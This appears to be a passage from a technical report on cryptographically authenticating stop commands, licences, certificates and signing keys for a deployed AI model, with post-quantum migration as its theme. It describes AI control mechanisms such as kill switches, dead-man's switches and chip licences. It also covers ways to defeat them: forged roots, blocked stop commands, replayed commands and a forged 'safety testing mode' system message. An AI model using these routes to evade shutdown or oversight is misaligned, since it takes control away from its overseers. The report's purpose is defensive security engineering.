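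Pasting a signed command into a conversation doesn't help the model authenticate it. The model can't reliably do the arithmetic needed to verify an ML-DSA signature just by reading it. It could run a verification program, but an attacker who controls the conversation might supply both the program and the public key.

A separate control program can verify a stop command, end the model's processes and block its passwords and access keys, so the command doesn't need to reach the model. Blocking access matters because, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out, a powerful AI system runs across many computers and can't be stopped by unplugging one of them. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

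A new system prompt has to reach the model, so the control program should verify it and then insert it in the system role. This protects against outsiders, but the bank's administrators could alter the software and put any text in that role. The developer can make this harder by requiring attestation of the control program before releasing the file key.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how its Claude models should behave, tells Claude to assume by default that it is not talking with Anthropic and to be suspicious of unverified claims that it is. Claude should comply with a genuine request from Anthropic to pause or stop, even if Claude disagrees. It can be less wary of unverified instructions to be more cautious than of unverified instructions to unlock behaviors.

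OpenAI relies more on the roles. Its models should give no authority to quoted text, attached files or tool output unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates it. The company warns that if an application inserts outside text without marking it, the model may find it "extremely difficult" to distinguish that text from real instructions. Some rules hold even against a genuine system message. In one of OpenAI's examples, a system message announces a "safety testing mode" with no safety policies, and the model should still refuse a prohibited request. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such rules as explicit boundaries that users and developers can't override. These rules limit what an attacker could achieve with a forged system prompt.

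Anthropic's leniency towards messages that ask Claude to be more cautious is sensible in a chat, where a user could ask for the same restraint anyway. It works less well for an agent that runs a bank's payments, where a false "stop" causes an outage. Anthropic reduces this risk by telling Claude to treat instructions in emails, documents and search results as information rather than commands.

Anthropic also tells Claude that if someone steals its weights, the people instructing it are no longer legitimate. But a thief controls the software that assigns the roles, and can hide the theft and retrain the model. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended, so these rules are a useful second defence behind the signature check.

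### Forged, blocked and replayed commands

An attacker who obtains the stop key can shut down the systems of every customer that trusts it. Using a separate key for each customer limits the damage. As with updates, the receiver should also reject large jumps in the sequence number, so that one forged "stop" with a very high number can't block every later "resume".

Replay and blocking need different defences. Suppose command 41 lets the model make payments for a week. On the second day the developer finds a flaw and sends command 42 to withdraw that permission. If 42 arrives, the receiver will reject a replay of 41. If an attacker blocks 42, the model can keep making payments until the permission lapses about five days later. A one-day permission that the developer renews daily would cut that delay to less than a day. Each command should also list all the model's current permissions, so that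 a receiver that missed 42 is up to date once it gets 43.

Restoring a backup can defeat the sequence check because it brings back an old sequence number along with the old permissions. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, suggests recording the number in one-time-writable memory on the chip, but notes that only tens or hundreds of bits may be available. At one bit per weekly licence, 100 bits would last less than two years. Alternatively, the receiver can request a fresh authorisation each time it starts.

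That method also suits the disconnected device. The device displays a random number, a courier takes it to the developer, and the developer signs a command that includes it. The device accepts only a signed command containing its current number, so it needs no clock to detect a replay. It can also make a permission expire without a clock by counting the computation it performs. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, or about 7.7 days at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

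Requiring several signatures protects against a stolen key but can delay an urgent command. If three signers are each independently reachable 95% of the time, a command that needs all three fails about one time in seven, compared with one time in 138 if it needs any two and one in 8,000 if it needs only one. The developer should therefore let any one signer stop the model and require two to resume it or lift a restriction. However, this allows someone with one stolen key to cause an outage.

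### Stopping or continuing without a valid message

A receiver can't distinguish a blocked stop command from one that nobody sent. The only sure remedy is a dead-man's switch, which stops the system unless it keeps receiving permission to run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) adopts one because an "off" signal can't be sent reliably to a chip in an unknown, shielded location. OpenAI applies a similar principle to tasks that its models carry out on their own. Each task needs a shutdown timer, and when the timer runs out, the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. OpenAI staff also pause suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios.

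The argument for letting a disconnected model keep running is that, as with missed updates, an automatic shutdown would let anyone who can cut the connection stop the model. A failure at the developer would also stop every customer's model at once, including those in hospitals. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, therefore requires that a model be able to answer without contacting the authority that licenses it. The authority issues a licence in advance, and the device enforces it locally. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time to restore communications or carry new licences by hand.

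*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a middle course, in which chips run at reduced capacity when a licence expires. Limiting what the model can do is probably more useful than slowing it down. At the bank, permission to make payments might lapse after a day without contact and access to customer records after a week, while the model continues to answer staff questions for a month. A model that could help someone build a weapon should stop within hours, because an outage would do far less harm than misuse.

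Stopping a model can cause damage if it is halfway through a transfer or controls machinery. OpenAI tells its models to prepare for sudden shutdowns before taking irreversible steps, for example by backing up their state. The control program can also give the model a minute to finish safely before ending the process.

### Post-quantum identity for AI agents

Instructions increasingly come from other AI agents, models that take actions such as sending messages or running programs. Several proposals give each agent its own signing key. *The Aegis Protocol* (2025) requires ML-KEM and ML-DSA for messages between agents. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that make payments, offers ML-DSA-44 as an option alongside classical signatures. This option protects against quantum forgery only if receivers reject messages that carry only a classical signature.

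*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) makes cryptographic identity the main basis for trusting an agent and calls an agent's signature "incorruptible proof". Its example uses an Ethereum-based identifier. Ethereum accounts use the same elliptic curve as Bitcoin, so an attacker could forge these signatures after Q-day, when quantum computers can break that curve.

Post-quantum signatures are fast enough to authenticate instructions to a running AI system. In *Quantum-Secure-by-Construction (QSC)*, Bishwas, Sen and colleagues (2026) measured 0.34 milliseconds to sign a message and 0.08 milliseconds to verify it, while each exchange between agents in their cloud test took about 300 milliseconds, mostly because of the network. Their system blocked all 100,000 altered or replayed messages in a simulation, but any correct signature and replay check should do that. It detects replays by storing every nonce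 it receives, a list that keeps growing while the system runs, whereas a sequence number takes 8 bytes.

A valid identity is also weak evidence that an agent is behaving properly. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, concludes that none of these credentials can verify whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or manipulated. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into requesting a payment, the agent signs the request with its real key. Identity still helps to name the target of a stop command and withdraw one agent's access. Agents' keys can be replaced within hours, so the developer's long-lived command key should get post-quantum protection first.

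### Licences that a chip checks

Petrie's 2024 design adds a licence check to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence identifies one chip and contains a number that increases with each new licence, an allowance of clock cycles and a regulator's signature. The regulator can issue licences in advance, but owners could then stockpile them to keep their chips running during a halt. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so an attacker who can forge the chip maker's signature could install firmware with no licence check. The regulator's and chip maker's signatures therefore both need to be post-quantum.

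Petrie's 2025 design builds thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Every block generates a random number, waits for a licence signed for that number, and disables a small but essential part of the chip if none arrives. Because each licence is tied to a newly generated number, licences can't be stockpiled. Even 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100's transistors.

The main version checks elliptic-curve signatures against a public key built permanently into the circuit. After Q-day, an attacker could forge licences for every chip that shares the key, and no update could replace the key. Petrie recommends making some blocks quantum-resistant and giving others symmetric keys. If a tenth of 10,000 blocks used symmetric keys, an attacker who could forge the elliptic-curve licences would still face 1,000 disabled blocks. But the licensing authority would have to store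 a secret for each of those blocks, and a thief who copied all the secrets could unlock all 1,000.

None of this is ready to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes hardware off-switches and on-chip metering as still in research and development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes severe, unsolved problems in securing such chips and warns that a flaw could require replacing millions of them. More ambitious designs, such as the one in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), would require a licence only for certain kinds of computation, so the chip would have more to check.

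Licences also control chips rather than weights, so a thief could run the stolen example model on any chip that doesn't need a licence. For now, a developer can get some of the same control through the key service that releases the file key. If the service stops releasing the key, a machine that restarts can't reload the model, but one already running will continue until something else stops it.

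## Replacing certificates and roots of trust

Even if the developer signs the example model, its stop commands and its server certificates with ML-DSA, an attacker with a quantum computer can still deceive any receiver that also trusts an old elliptic-curve root. The developer therefore has to replace the root public keys that each receiver trusts. These keys are stored in operating systems, applications, firmware and chips, whose designers often never planned for the keys to change.

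### The order of work

| Step | Work | Assumption that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Create | Generate a post-quantum root key and certify the authorities below it | The HSM and every receiver support the chosen algorithm |
| 2. Deliver | Install the new public key on every system that trusts the old one | Nobody can forge messages on the delivery channel yet, and the developer knows where all the systems are |
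| 3. Issue | Give servers, devices and signing keys new certificates | Every signature up to the root is post-quantum |
| 4. Re-sign | Sign firmware, key lists and release manifests again | The developer can still tell which copies are genuine |
| 5. Remove | Delete the old root everywhere | Nothing in use still needs it |

An ML-DSA key does not protect a data centre against impersonation if a certificate authority signed the data centre's certificate with RSA. After Q-day, an attacker can forge the authority's signature on a certificate that contains the data centre's name and the attacker's own ML-DSA key.

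The NSA's December 2026 advisory follows much the same order. iTnews reported that organisations first need post-quantum certificate authorities and roots, and then have to reissue certificates and re-sign software and firmware. TecnoAndroid's *NSA, sei passi per accelerare la crittografia post quantistica* adds that they should review every certificate in the standard X.509 format and assign each one an owner to handle renewals. They should also delete obsolete roots and certificate chains from their settings, and those that buy certificates should ask their suppliers about upgrades.

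The advisory gives RSA-3072 and P-384 as interim choices for organisations that run their own certificate authorities. Either would help if the rumoured weakness in P-256 is real, but neither resists a quantum computer. An organisation that installs a new classical root will therefore have to distribute another root later. A developer that controls both ends of a connection should go straight to a post-quantum root.

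Stern sketched a slower schedule for the NSA in March 2026. New equipment gets a quantum-resistant hardware root in year 0, the new root authority starts in year 1, new devices get post-quantum credentials in year 2, and protocols switch over in year 3. An organisation should "consider" turning off its old root only from year 4. If year 0 is 2026, the old root would be turned off in 2030 at the earliest, which is too late for a Q-day at the end of 2029. A developer with five connected sites should be able to move faster, though the US military may not.

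### Delivering the new root before Q-day

Suppose the bank's machines trust an elliptic-curve key, O, and the developer wants them to trust a post-quantum key, N. The developer signs the message "trust N" with O and sends it. Each machine checks the signature against its copy of O and stores N.

After Q-day, an attacker can sign "trust M" with O, where M is the attacker's own post-quantum key. A machine that still trusts O can't distinguish this message from a genuine one. Once it has stored M, it will accept the attacker's updates, which carry valid post-quantum signatures, and may reject the developer's. Sending the message over a connection with ML-KEM doesn't prevent this, because the machine still identifies the server through a classical certificate.

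Each machine must therefore receive the new root while the old root is still secure. It must also stop accepting roots signed with the old root alone, or an attacker could add a malicious root even after the new one has arrived. The same applies to software updates, since a forged update could rewrite the list of trusted keys.

TUF, the update framework described earlier, handles this well for machines that update in time. A machine with version 2 of the root list accepts version 3 only if enough of version 2's keys have signed it. If version 2 contains only post-quantum keys, forging O no longer helps. But a machine still on version 1 will accept any version 2 with enough signatures from version 1's keys. TUF also requires signatures from the new keys, but an attacker who forges version 2 generates those keys and can sign with them.

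Any machine that misses the new root remains vulnerable to forged updates, so the developer should track installation on each machine. The developer can do this by sending each machine a harmless update signed only with N and checking whether it installs. A download record isn't enough, because the machine may have failed to install the file or may have an application that keeps its own list of roots.

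Because delivery is so hard to repeat, the developer should send two roots together. An ML-DSA-87 key can handle ordinary work, while an SLH-DSA-256s key stays offline and is authorized only to replace the root list. The second public key takes 64 bytes. If someone later breaks ML-DSA, the developer can use the SLH-DSA key to install a replacement for the ML-DSA root.

### A device that is offline on Q-day

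Suppose the disconnected device can store new roots, and a courier brings it updates every May. The developer creates N in July 2029, Q-day comes that December, and the courier arrives in May 2030 with "trust N", signed with O. The device accepts the message, but it would also accept a forged "trust M" if someone had swapped the drive on the way. A date in the message doesn't help, because a forger can also write July 2029.

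If the developer had created N by April 2029, the courier could have delivered it safely that May. Annual visits can therefore bring the deadline forward by up to a year. Since nobody knows when Q-day will come, the developer should have the new root ready for the next visit. It can also install N at the factory in devices not yet sold, together with the program that checks N's signatures, even if it won't use either for several years.

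If delivery has to happen after Q-day, the device's own check provides no protection. The developer can send the hash of N by a separate route, and the technician can compare it with the hash on the device's screen before approving the new root. But if an attacker has already installed forged software, the screen may display whatever hash the technician expects. The technician would then have to reinstall everything through hardware that doesn't depend on the existing software, or replace the device.

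Spare servers and backups have the same weakness. A server that has sat in the bank's storeroom since 2028 will still trust O when someone switches it on in 2031, and so will a virtual machine restored from an old backup. Staff should install N and delete O before connecting either one to a network.

### A verification key fixed in a chip

In many devices, the first program to run is in read-only memory, along with a public key or its hash. This program checks the bootloader's signature. The bootloader checks the operating system, which checks the model's manifest. Suppose the developer uses SLH-DSA for the last two checks, but the key in read-only memory is an elliptic-curve key. After Q-day, an attacker can forge the signature on a bootloader that skips the later checks, and the device will load altered weights.

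Some chips have spare slots where the owner can permanently write a replacement key. This solves the problem only if the read-only program can check post-quantum signatures. Otherwise the replacement has to be another classical key, which Shor's algorithm can also break.

If the chip can't be changed, the developer can try to prevent it from loading forged bootloaders. A physical switch can block writes to the bootloader's storage, or a second chip can check the bootloader with a post-quantum signature before the main chip starts. Both require suitable hardware, and an attacker who can open the device may get around them.

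The NSA recommends isolating systems that can't be upgraded and watching their traffic for old cryptography, according to iTnews. This suits a server at the bank, but the disconnected device is already isolated, and its main exposure is the drive that brings its updates. The practical remedy for such a device is to replace it. The NSA tells owners to plan for replacement and to buy systems with enough memory and processing power for future algorithms, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. In earlier slides, the NSA noted that hardware roots of trust have to stay secure for the life of the hardware, which can easily mean a lead time of ten years.

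An attacker who can forge firmware signatures needs only a device that still accepts the old key, and neither the device nor the firmware has to be old. Some specialists doubt that this is a serious threat. In the mailing-list discussion *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, one participant warned about roots fixed at manufacture and update mechanisms that Q-day would compromise. A reply accepted that firmware was probably the exception to the rule that forging old signatures is pointless, but said that installing firmware with a forged 2025 signature on a computer in 2035 "does not sound extremely plausible". This objection has some force for laptops, which people replace every few years, but it is much weaker for the disconnected device, which will check updates against the same key until 2037.

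*Merkle Tree Certificates Deployment Use Cases* (Gray, Klaussner and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring for "frozen" devices that must keep using classical certificates. The operator signs a record for each device, naming the one authority and algorithm allowed for its certificates. A monitor watches a log of new certificates and raises an alarm if one breaks the rule. This can catch a configuration error or a dishonest employee. It won't catch a certificate that someone forges with a quantum computer and never logs, unless the systems that talk to the device reject unlogged certificates.

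### Post-quantum certificates in a web handshake

A typical web handshake carries five signatures and two public keys, according to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates. The table compares the usual P-256 signatures with ML-DSA-44.

| Part of the handshake | P-256 (bytes) | ML-DSA-44 (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Server's signature on the handshake | 64 | 2,420 |
| Intermediate authority's signature on the server's certificate | 64 | 2,420 |
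| Root's signature on the intermediate authority's certificate | 64 | 2,420 |
| Two signed receipts from public certificate logs | 128 | 4,840 |
| Server's public key | 64 | 1,312 |
| Intermediate authority's public key | 64 | 1,312 |
| Total | 448 | 14,724 |

The browser already has the root's public key, so the server doesn't send it. The receipts show that the certificate is in public logs, where a website's owner can look for certificates they never requested.

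On a new connection, a server typically sends about ten packets, or 14.6 KB, before it waits for a reply. The ML-DSA-44 keys and signatures alone slightly exceed that, so the browser may need another round trip before the page starts to load. For a page of only 30 KB, they increase the data sent by almost half. Let's Encrypt cites Cloudflare research showing that a meaningful share of connections fail at these sizes and the rest get slower.

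For the example model, 14,724 bytes is about 15 billionths of the transfer and takes 12 microseconds to send on a 10-gigabit line, so the developer has room for much larger signatures. Suppose its private root signs the intermediate certificate with SLH-DSA-256s and everything else uses ML-DSA-87. Without log receipts, the handshake then has one SLH-DSA signature, two ML-DSA signatures and two ML-DSA public keys, which total 44,230 bytes. Sending them for 100 parallel connections would take only about 3.5 milliseconds.

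Certificate size matters on very slow links. At 9.6 kilobits a second, the ML-DSA-44 handshake data would take 12 seconds to send, three times as long as the complete stop command with its ML-DSA-87 signature. A small device on such a link should check signed commands directly, without opening a TLS connection for each one.

### Merkle Tree Certificates

Merkle Tree Certificates reduce the size of web handshakes by letting an authority sign many certificates at once. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Merkle Tree Certificates*, describe how this works:

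1. The authority adds each new certificate's details to a public log.
2. It hashes the entries and combines the hashes in pairs until one is left, as LMS does with its one-time keys.
3. It signs that last hash, and other organisations can add their signatures after checking that the authority hasn't rewritten the log.
4. Each server receives a proof consisting of the neighbouring hash at every level. A browser uses these to recompute the last hash and confirm that the certificate is in the batch.

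The browser can get the last hash of a large batch, called a landmark, in advance through its normal updates. It then needs no signature from the authority during the handshake.

Benjamin and colleagues consider an authority that issues 4.4 million certificates an hour and creates a landmark every hour. Each proof needs 23 hashes of 32 bytes, or 736 bytes. With ML-DSA-44, the server sends this proof, one signature and one public key. Together they take 4,468 bytes, less than a third of the conventional handshake's 14,724. If certificates last seven days, the browser stores at most 338 hashes for the authority, about 11 KB.

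Let's Encrypt says this handshake is smaller than today's, but that doesn't follow from its figures for keys and signatures, which come to 448 bytes with P-256 and 1,792 with RSA-2048. The comparison may include the rest of the data in today's certificates.

A browser without a recent landmark needs a "standalone" certificate, which includes the authority's signature and any others the browser requires. Landmarks also make the browser's update channel more important, because an attacker who can forge updates could install a false landmark and present certificates that match it. Browser makers therefore need post-quantum signatures on their updates first.

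Valenta's *MTC experiment early results* describes a trial by Cloudflare and Chrome with 1,000 domains and half the users of recent Chrome beta versions. The largest proof was 512 bytes, and Valenta expected 700 to 800 bytes at the scale of the whole web. A conventional certificate backed each Merkle tree certificate, which limited the trial to classical signatures. The trial therefore tested landmark delivery and proof size, but not post-quantum authentication.

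The size saving makes little difference when transferring a terabyte of weights, but a developer with many devices may want to issue certificates in batches. It could certify 10,000 devices with one signature from its HSM and a 448-byte proof of 14 hashes for each device.

Gray and colleagues recommend standalone certificates for signed software, including software on systems with no network. A device that relied on landmarks would have to keep old ones to check old certificates, which would take about 1.9 MB for ten years at 512 bytes a day. A device that uses landmarks should remember the largest log it has accepted and reject any smaller one, so that nobody can pass off an old landmark as current after the device has been offline for a long time.

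### Public authorities and the developer's own

The developer's website needs a certificate from a public authority because visitors' browsers already trust that authority's root. Browser makers decide which roots to include, so the developer can't introduce post-quantum certificates on its website by itself. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) says Chrome has no immediate plan to accept conventional post-quantum certificates from public authorities, but will accept Merkle Tree Certificates through a separate list of roots.

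Because weight transfers don't involve browsers, the developer can run a private authority, install its root at both ends and use ordinary X.509 certificates with ML-DSA signatures. RFC 9881 already standardises these certificates. This is the better choice for the training cluster and the data centre, and for the bank if it agrees to install the root.

A private root also gives an attacker fewer keys to choose from. A machine with a typical public list trusts dozens of authorities, and any of them can usually issue a certificate for any name. After Q-day, an attacker would need to break only one classical key on that list to impersonate the data centre. For weight transfers, the cluster should therefore trust only the developer's root, rather than adding that root to the machine's public list.

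The drawback is that the developer itself has to deliver the root and detect misuse of its certificate authority. Gray and colleagues point out that an intruder with administrative access could issue a certificate and then delete the record of it. They recommend a log run by an independent party that keeps copies the intruder can't alter. Benjamin and colleagues allow private systems to check only the authority's signature, which is simpler but doesn't ensure that anyone outside can see a fraudulent certificate. An independent log is worth the extra work for certificates that authorise update signing. For the server certificates of five sites, a short list of approved keys serves the same purpose.

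### Support in late 2026

Post-quantum certificates are much less common than post-quantum key agreement. In June 2026 Cloudflare said that only its own early pilots used them and that it expected no broad support before 2027.

| Organisation or technology | Status or plan |
|---|---|
| ML-DSA in X.509 certificates | Published standard; its use in TLS was still a draft in June |
| Merkle Tree Certificates | Draft version 08, dated 1 November 2026; not yet a standard |
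| Let's Encrypt | Test service planned for late 2026, production in 2027 |
| Chrome, public authorities | First Merkle Tree Certificates planned for early 2027, separate root programme for the third quarter |
| Chrome, private authorities | Support for conventional post-quantum certificates planned for 2026 |
| Cloudflare | ML-DSA on connections to customers' servers planned for mid-2026, Merkle Tree Certificates for visitors by mid-2027 |
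| US Department of War | Post-quantum root planned for 2027 |
| HSMs and certificate authority products | Still "transitioning" on the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list in June |

The draft's date comes from *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)*, the IETF page of the group writing the standard. Stern gave the date for the Department of War.

CISA's label describes the market as a whole, so some HSMs may already support ML-DSA. Before buying one, the developer should ask the supplier to sign a certificate with the exact algorithm and size the developer plans to use, then test that certificate on the oldest system that will have to accept it. The developer should make passing this test a condition of purchase, because relying on a promise of future support could delay the first step and everything that depends on it.

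### Turning off classical certificates

Giving the data centre an ML-DSA certificate does not prevent impersonation if the cluster still accepts certificates under the old elliptic-curve root. After Q-day, an attacker who can redirect traffic can forge a certificate under that root, pose as the data centre and receive the model over an ML-KEM connection. The new certificate is never checked, because the real data centre takes no part in the connection.

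Stern uses a network that is 99% upgraded to show how encryption and authentication differ. A connection between two randomly chosen machines has post-quantum encryption if both have upgraded, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. But an attacker can impersonate any of the remaining 1% to every other machine. If the other machines accept the old root for any name, the attacker can impersonate upgraded machines as well.

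If some equipment can't upgrade yet, the developer should limit which devices the old root can authenticate. The cluster's settings might accept the old root's certificates only from one old monitoring device and require a post-quantum certificate from every server that receives weights. A forger could then pose as the monitoring device but not as the data centre. Google plans a similar option that will let websites tell Chrome to accept only their quantum-resistant certificates. Cloudflare says the public web needs such protection because servers have to keep supporting old browsers.

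Gray and colleagues suggest comparing certificate logs with connection records. If the log shows that a server has a post-quantum certificate but every recorded connection used a classical one, someone may be interfering. They also suggest raising an alarm whenever an authority issues a classical certificate to a machine that has finished upgrading. Both checks could reveal mistakes during the transition, but the first detects an attack only afterwards, when the weights may already have been stolen.

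Before deleting the old root, the developer can disable it at one site and see which connections fail. The developer should then remove it from running systems, installation images and backups. Cloudflare says passwords and access tokens that passed through the old systems also need replacing, since an attacker may have obtained them while those systems were vulnerable.

### Why revocation often fails

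An authority can revoke a certificate before it expires, either by adding its serial number to a published list or by answering queries about its status. Many programs connect anyway if they can't reach the list or get an answer. An attacker who controls the network can therefore get these programs to accept a revoked certificate by blocking the check.

After Q-day, an attacker can get around revocation without blocking the revocation list. If the authority signs the list with the old root, the attacker can forge an empty one. The attacker can also give a forged certificate an unused serial number, and the authority can't list a certificate it doesn't know about. Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen server key, but not from an authority whose key has been broken, because the forger chooses the expiry date.

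Revoking the root is harder still, since no higher authority can withdraw it. Each receiver has to delete it, which in practice requires another update, sent over a channel that the attacker can't forge.

Merkle Tree Certificates let a receiver reject ranges of serial numbers, even without knowing which certificates they contain. For example, if an intruder took control of a certificate authority after it issued certificate 5,000,000, browsers could reject all later certificates and keep accepting the earlier ones. Google also wants to replace current revocation lists with a system that focuses on stolen keys. Both methods depend on browsers receiving regular updates.

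For a few fixed sites, the developer can avoid revocation lists by storing the hash of each approved server key on the training cluster. Five SHA-384 hashes take 240 bytes. If the data centre loses its key, the developer deletes that hash, and the next connection fails even if the certificate is otherwise valid. A deletion can't reach the disconnected device until the courier's next visit, so a signing key stolen in June could remain usable against it until the following May.

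## Storing, rotating and recovering keys

A stolen signing key can remain usable against the disconnected device for almost a year, so the developer should put most of its effort into preventing theft. The example model needs several kinds of private key, which require different precautions because losing a key can do very different damage from having it stolen.

### Who holds each key

| Private key | Location | Who must agree to use it | Backup |
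|---|---|---|---|
| Root (five ML-DSA-87 keys) | Five offline HSMs in different places | 3 of 5 holders | The spare keys |
| Recovery root (SLH-DSA-256s) | Five shares in separate safes | 3 of 5 people who hold no root key | The spare shares |
| Release signing | Three offline HSMs | 2 of 3 holders | The root holders can authorise new keys |
| Instruction signing | One HSM for each signer on duty | 1 to stop the model, 2 to resume it or lift a restriction | The root holders can authorise new keys |
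| Weight decryption | The HSM of each site's key service | Nobody for an approved machine, 2 people to change the approved list | None |

An HSM signs or decrypts inside the device, so an intruder on a connected computer can't copy the key. Ordinary software protects keys less well. In March 2026 abhinavagarwal07, in *Shall Destroy, Did Not*, reported that the cryptographic library wolfSSL left ML-DSA private keys in memory after signing. wolfSSL confirmed the problem but classed it as a bug, not a vulnerability. An intruder can still ask an HSM to sign something, so the HSM should also require approval from people, for example by giving each of them a smart card and PIN.

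Weight-decryption keys are better without a backup, because a backup gives a thief a second copy to steal. If a site loses its key, it generates a new pair and the developer encrypts the file key with the new public key. The developer does need a second way to unlock its own archive. Root keys are better with a backup, because if three of the five holders lose theirs, only the recovery root can change which keys the receivers trust.

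If an HSM has a backup, the developer should check how the manufacturer encrypts it. As with the weight files, AES-256 encryption remains safe after Q-day, unlike RSA. Several people can each hold a share of the AES key. Even an encrypted backup is risky for LMS keys, because restoring one can lead to the reuse of a one-time key.

A common way to split a key is to make it the constant term of a quadratic polynomial. If the secret is 7, the polynomial could be 7 + 2x + 3x², modulo 11. The five holders receive its values at x = 1 to 5 as their shares, which are 1, 1, 7, 8 and 4. Any three shares determine the polynomial, and the first three holders can recover the secret as 3×1 − 3×1 + 7 = 7. Two shares are consistent with every possible secret, so two holders learn nothing about it. Whoever combines three shares has the whole key, so the recovery holders should combine theirs only in an emergency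 and only inside an HSM.

### One absent, one dishonest and three compromised holders

Suppose Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eli each hold one of the five root keys, and receivers accept a new root list only if at least three of them have signed it.

If Ada is on a long flight, any three of the other four holders can sign. If each of the five holders is independently reachable 95% of the time, fewer than three will be reachable about once in 865 attempts.

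If Dan is dishonest, he can sign a malicious list, but he can't get the two other signatures it needs. If he refuses to sign a genuine list, Ben, Cleo and Eli can still approve it while Ada is away. He could do more harm by preparing the list himself and giving the others a false summary of it. Each holder should therefore open the list on a separate computer, compute its hash, and compare that with the hash on the HSM's own screen.

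An attacker who controls Cleo, Dan and Eli can sign a list that contains five new keys and removes Ada and Ben, who can't reverse it with two signatures. A public log would reveal the change. The recovery root could undo the change, but only if different people hold its shares, because otherwise the same three compromised holders could reassemble it. Receivers must also refuse to delete the recovery root on the authority of the ordinary root keys.

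If each of the five holders had an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of three being compromised would be about one in 100,000. In practice the risks aren't independent, since five identical HSMs may share a flaw. The developer should therefore buy no more than two of the five from the same supplier.

### Threshold signing with ML-DSA

Three ML-DSA-87 signatures take 13,881 bytes, so a connected receiver can easily check them separately. Some receivers, such as a chip with one verification key or software that checks an ordinary certificate, accept only a single signature. Threshold signing lets three holders produce that signature together without assembling the private key.

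Splitting an ML-DSA signing key among several holders is difficult because the signer has to discard responses that would reveal the secret. The holders would have to agree on whether to discard a response without showing it to one another. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (Celi, del Pino and colleagues) solves this by having each holder check a part of the response alone. If any three of five holders are to be able to sign, the private key is the sum of ten smaller secrets, each given to three holders. Any three holders then have all ten secrets, while any two are missing one. To sign, three holders divide the secrets four, four and two. Each computes a partial response and discards it if it would reveal information about their secrets. If none is discarded and the sum of the three is small enough, the result is a normal ML-DSA signature.

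With ML-DSA-44, each signing attempt takes about 2 milliseconds of computation and 73.5 KB of communication per holder, and about half the attempts succeed. These requirements are small but rise steeply with more holders. Eight holders can need up to 70 MB of communication each per attempt. Splitting an existing key reduces security by 7 to 12 bits, so the holders should generate the key in split form instead.

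*Mithril* (Celi, Delerue and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that a dishonest holder can't forge a signature but can keep signing from succeeding, and that the protocol doesn't identify the culprit. With five holders, the others can usually identify the culprit by trying different groups of three. An honest group has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing ten times in a row, so after ten failures the holders can try another group. If Dan is sabotaging the process, the six groups that include him fail and the four without him succeed. *Mithril* is the version of the scheme that the team is preparing for NIST. Its current code is a proof of concept, and the planned rewrite has to remove arithmetic whose running time may vary with the secret.

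TALUS, a rival scheme that supports any number of holders and needs only one or two rounds of messages, had a much more serious problem. *Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS* (Niot, 2026) showed that anyone who watched the holders generate a key could compute every share of its main secret with ordinary linear algebra. Niot also helped design *Mithril*, but the attack is simple enough for others to check. Kao and Chang have since replaced that version of TALUS with one that requires a fresh key after about 16,000 signatures (*TALUS*, 2026). A developer with four releases a year would never reach that limit, but an instruction key that signs 100 commands a day would reach it in under six months.

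NIST has heard preview talks on three threshold ML-DSA schemes, *Mithril*, TALUS and Quorus, and on threshold hash-based signatures, but the teams have yet to submit full packages. According to NIST (2026), the process leads to public analysis and a report that may recommend further steps, not directly to a standard. New designs keep appearing, such as *Pebble* (Kondi, Lapiha and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the work of Celi and colleagues.

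Threshold ML-DSA works, but it is too new for a root key that has to last ten years. For now, receivers should require a minimum number of separate signatures where they can. If a device accepts only one signature, a single HSM can hold the key and require cards from several holders before it signs. The holders then have to trust the HSM to enforce that rule.

### Two signing-key incidents at OpenAI

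On 31 March 2026, an automated job that signs OpenAI's macOS apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used programming library. The job had access to the certificate and other material that OpenAI uses to sign ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and the Atlas browser. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) gives the cause as a configuration error in which the job referred to a component by a label that can point to new code at any time, and accepted new packages without a waiting period. Google attributed the attack on Axios to a North Korean group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

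OpenAI concluded from the timing of the job's steps that the malware probably hadn't taken the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway and required all its macOS users to update. It didn't fully revoke the old certificate until 8 May, 38 days after the malware ran, because immediate revocation could have blocked genuine apps. The delay was tolerable because macOS also expects apps to be notarized, or approved by Apple, and OpenAI had stopped new notarizations under the old certificate.

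OpenAI soon had to replace the new certificate too. On 13 May, its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) disclosed that malware from another poisoned library had reached two employees' devices and stolen some credentials from internal source code repositories, which also contained signing certificates for macOS, Windows and iOS. OpenAI re-signed all its apps and planned to revoke the macOS certificate on 12 June. After the first incident, it had begun introducing a waiting period for new packages, but the two devices didn't have it yet. It found no malicious software signed with its certificates in either case.

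Post-quantum signatures would have made no difference, since an attacker who has the private key doesn't need to break the algorithm. Several other controls would have helped:

- An HSM would have kept the private keys out of the repositories, so the second attack could not have exposed them.
- In the first attack, malware in the signing job could still have asked an HSM for a signature. Requiring two people to approve each release would have blocked that request.
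- The holders might still approve an app that malware altered before they saw it. A second team can reduce this risk by building the app on separate machines and comparing the hashes.
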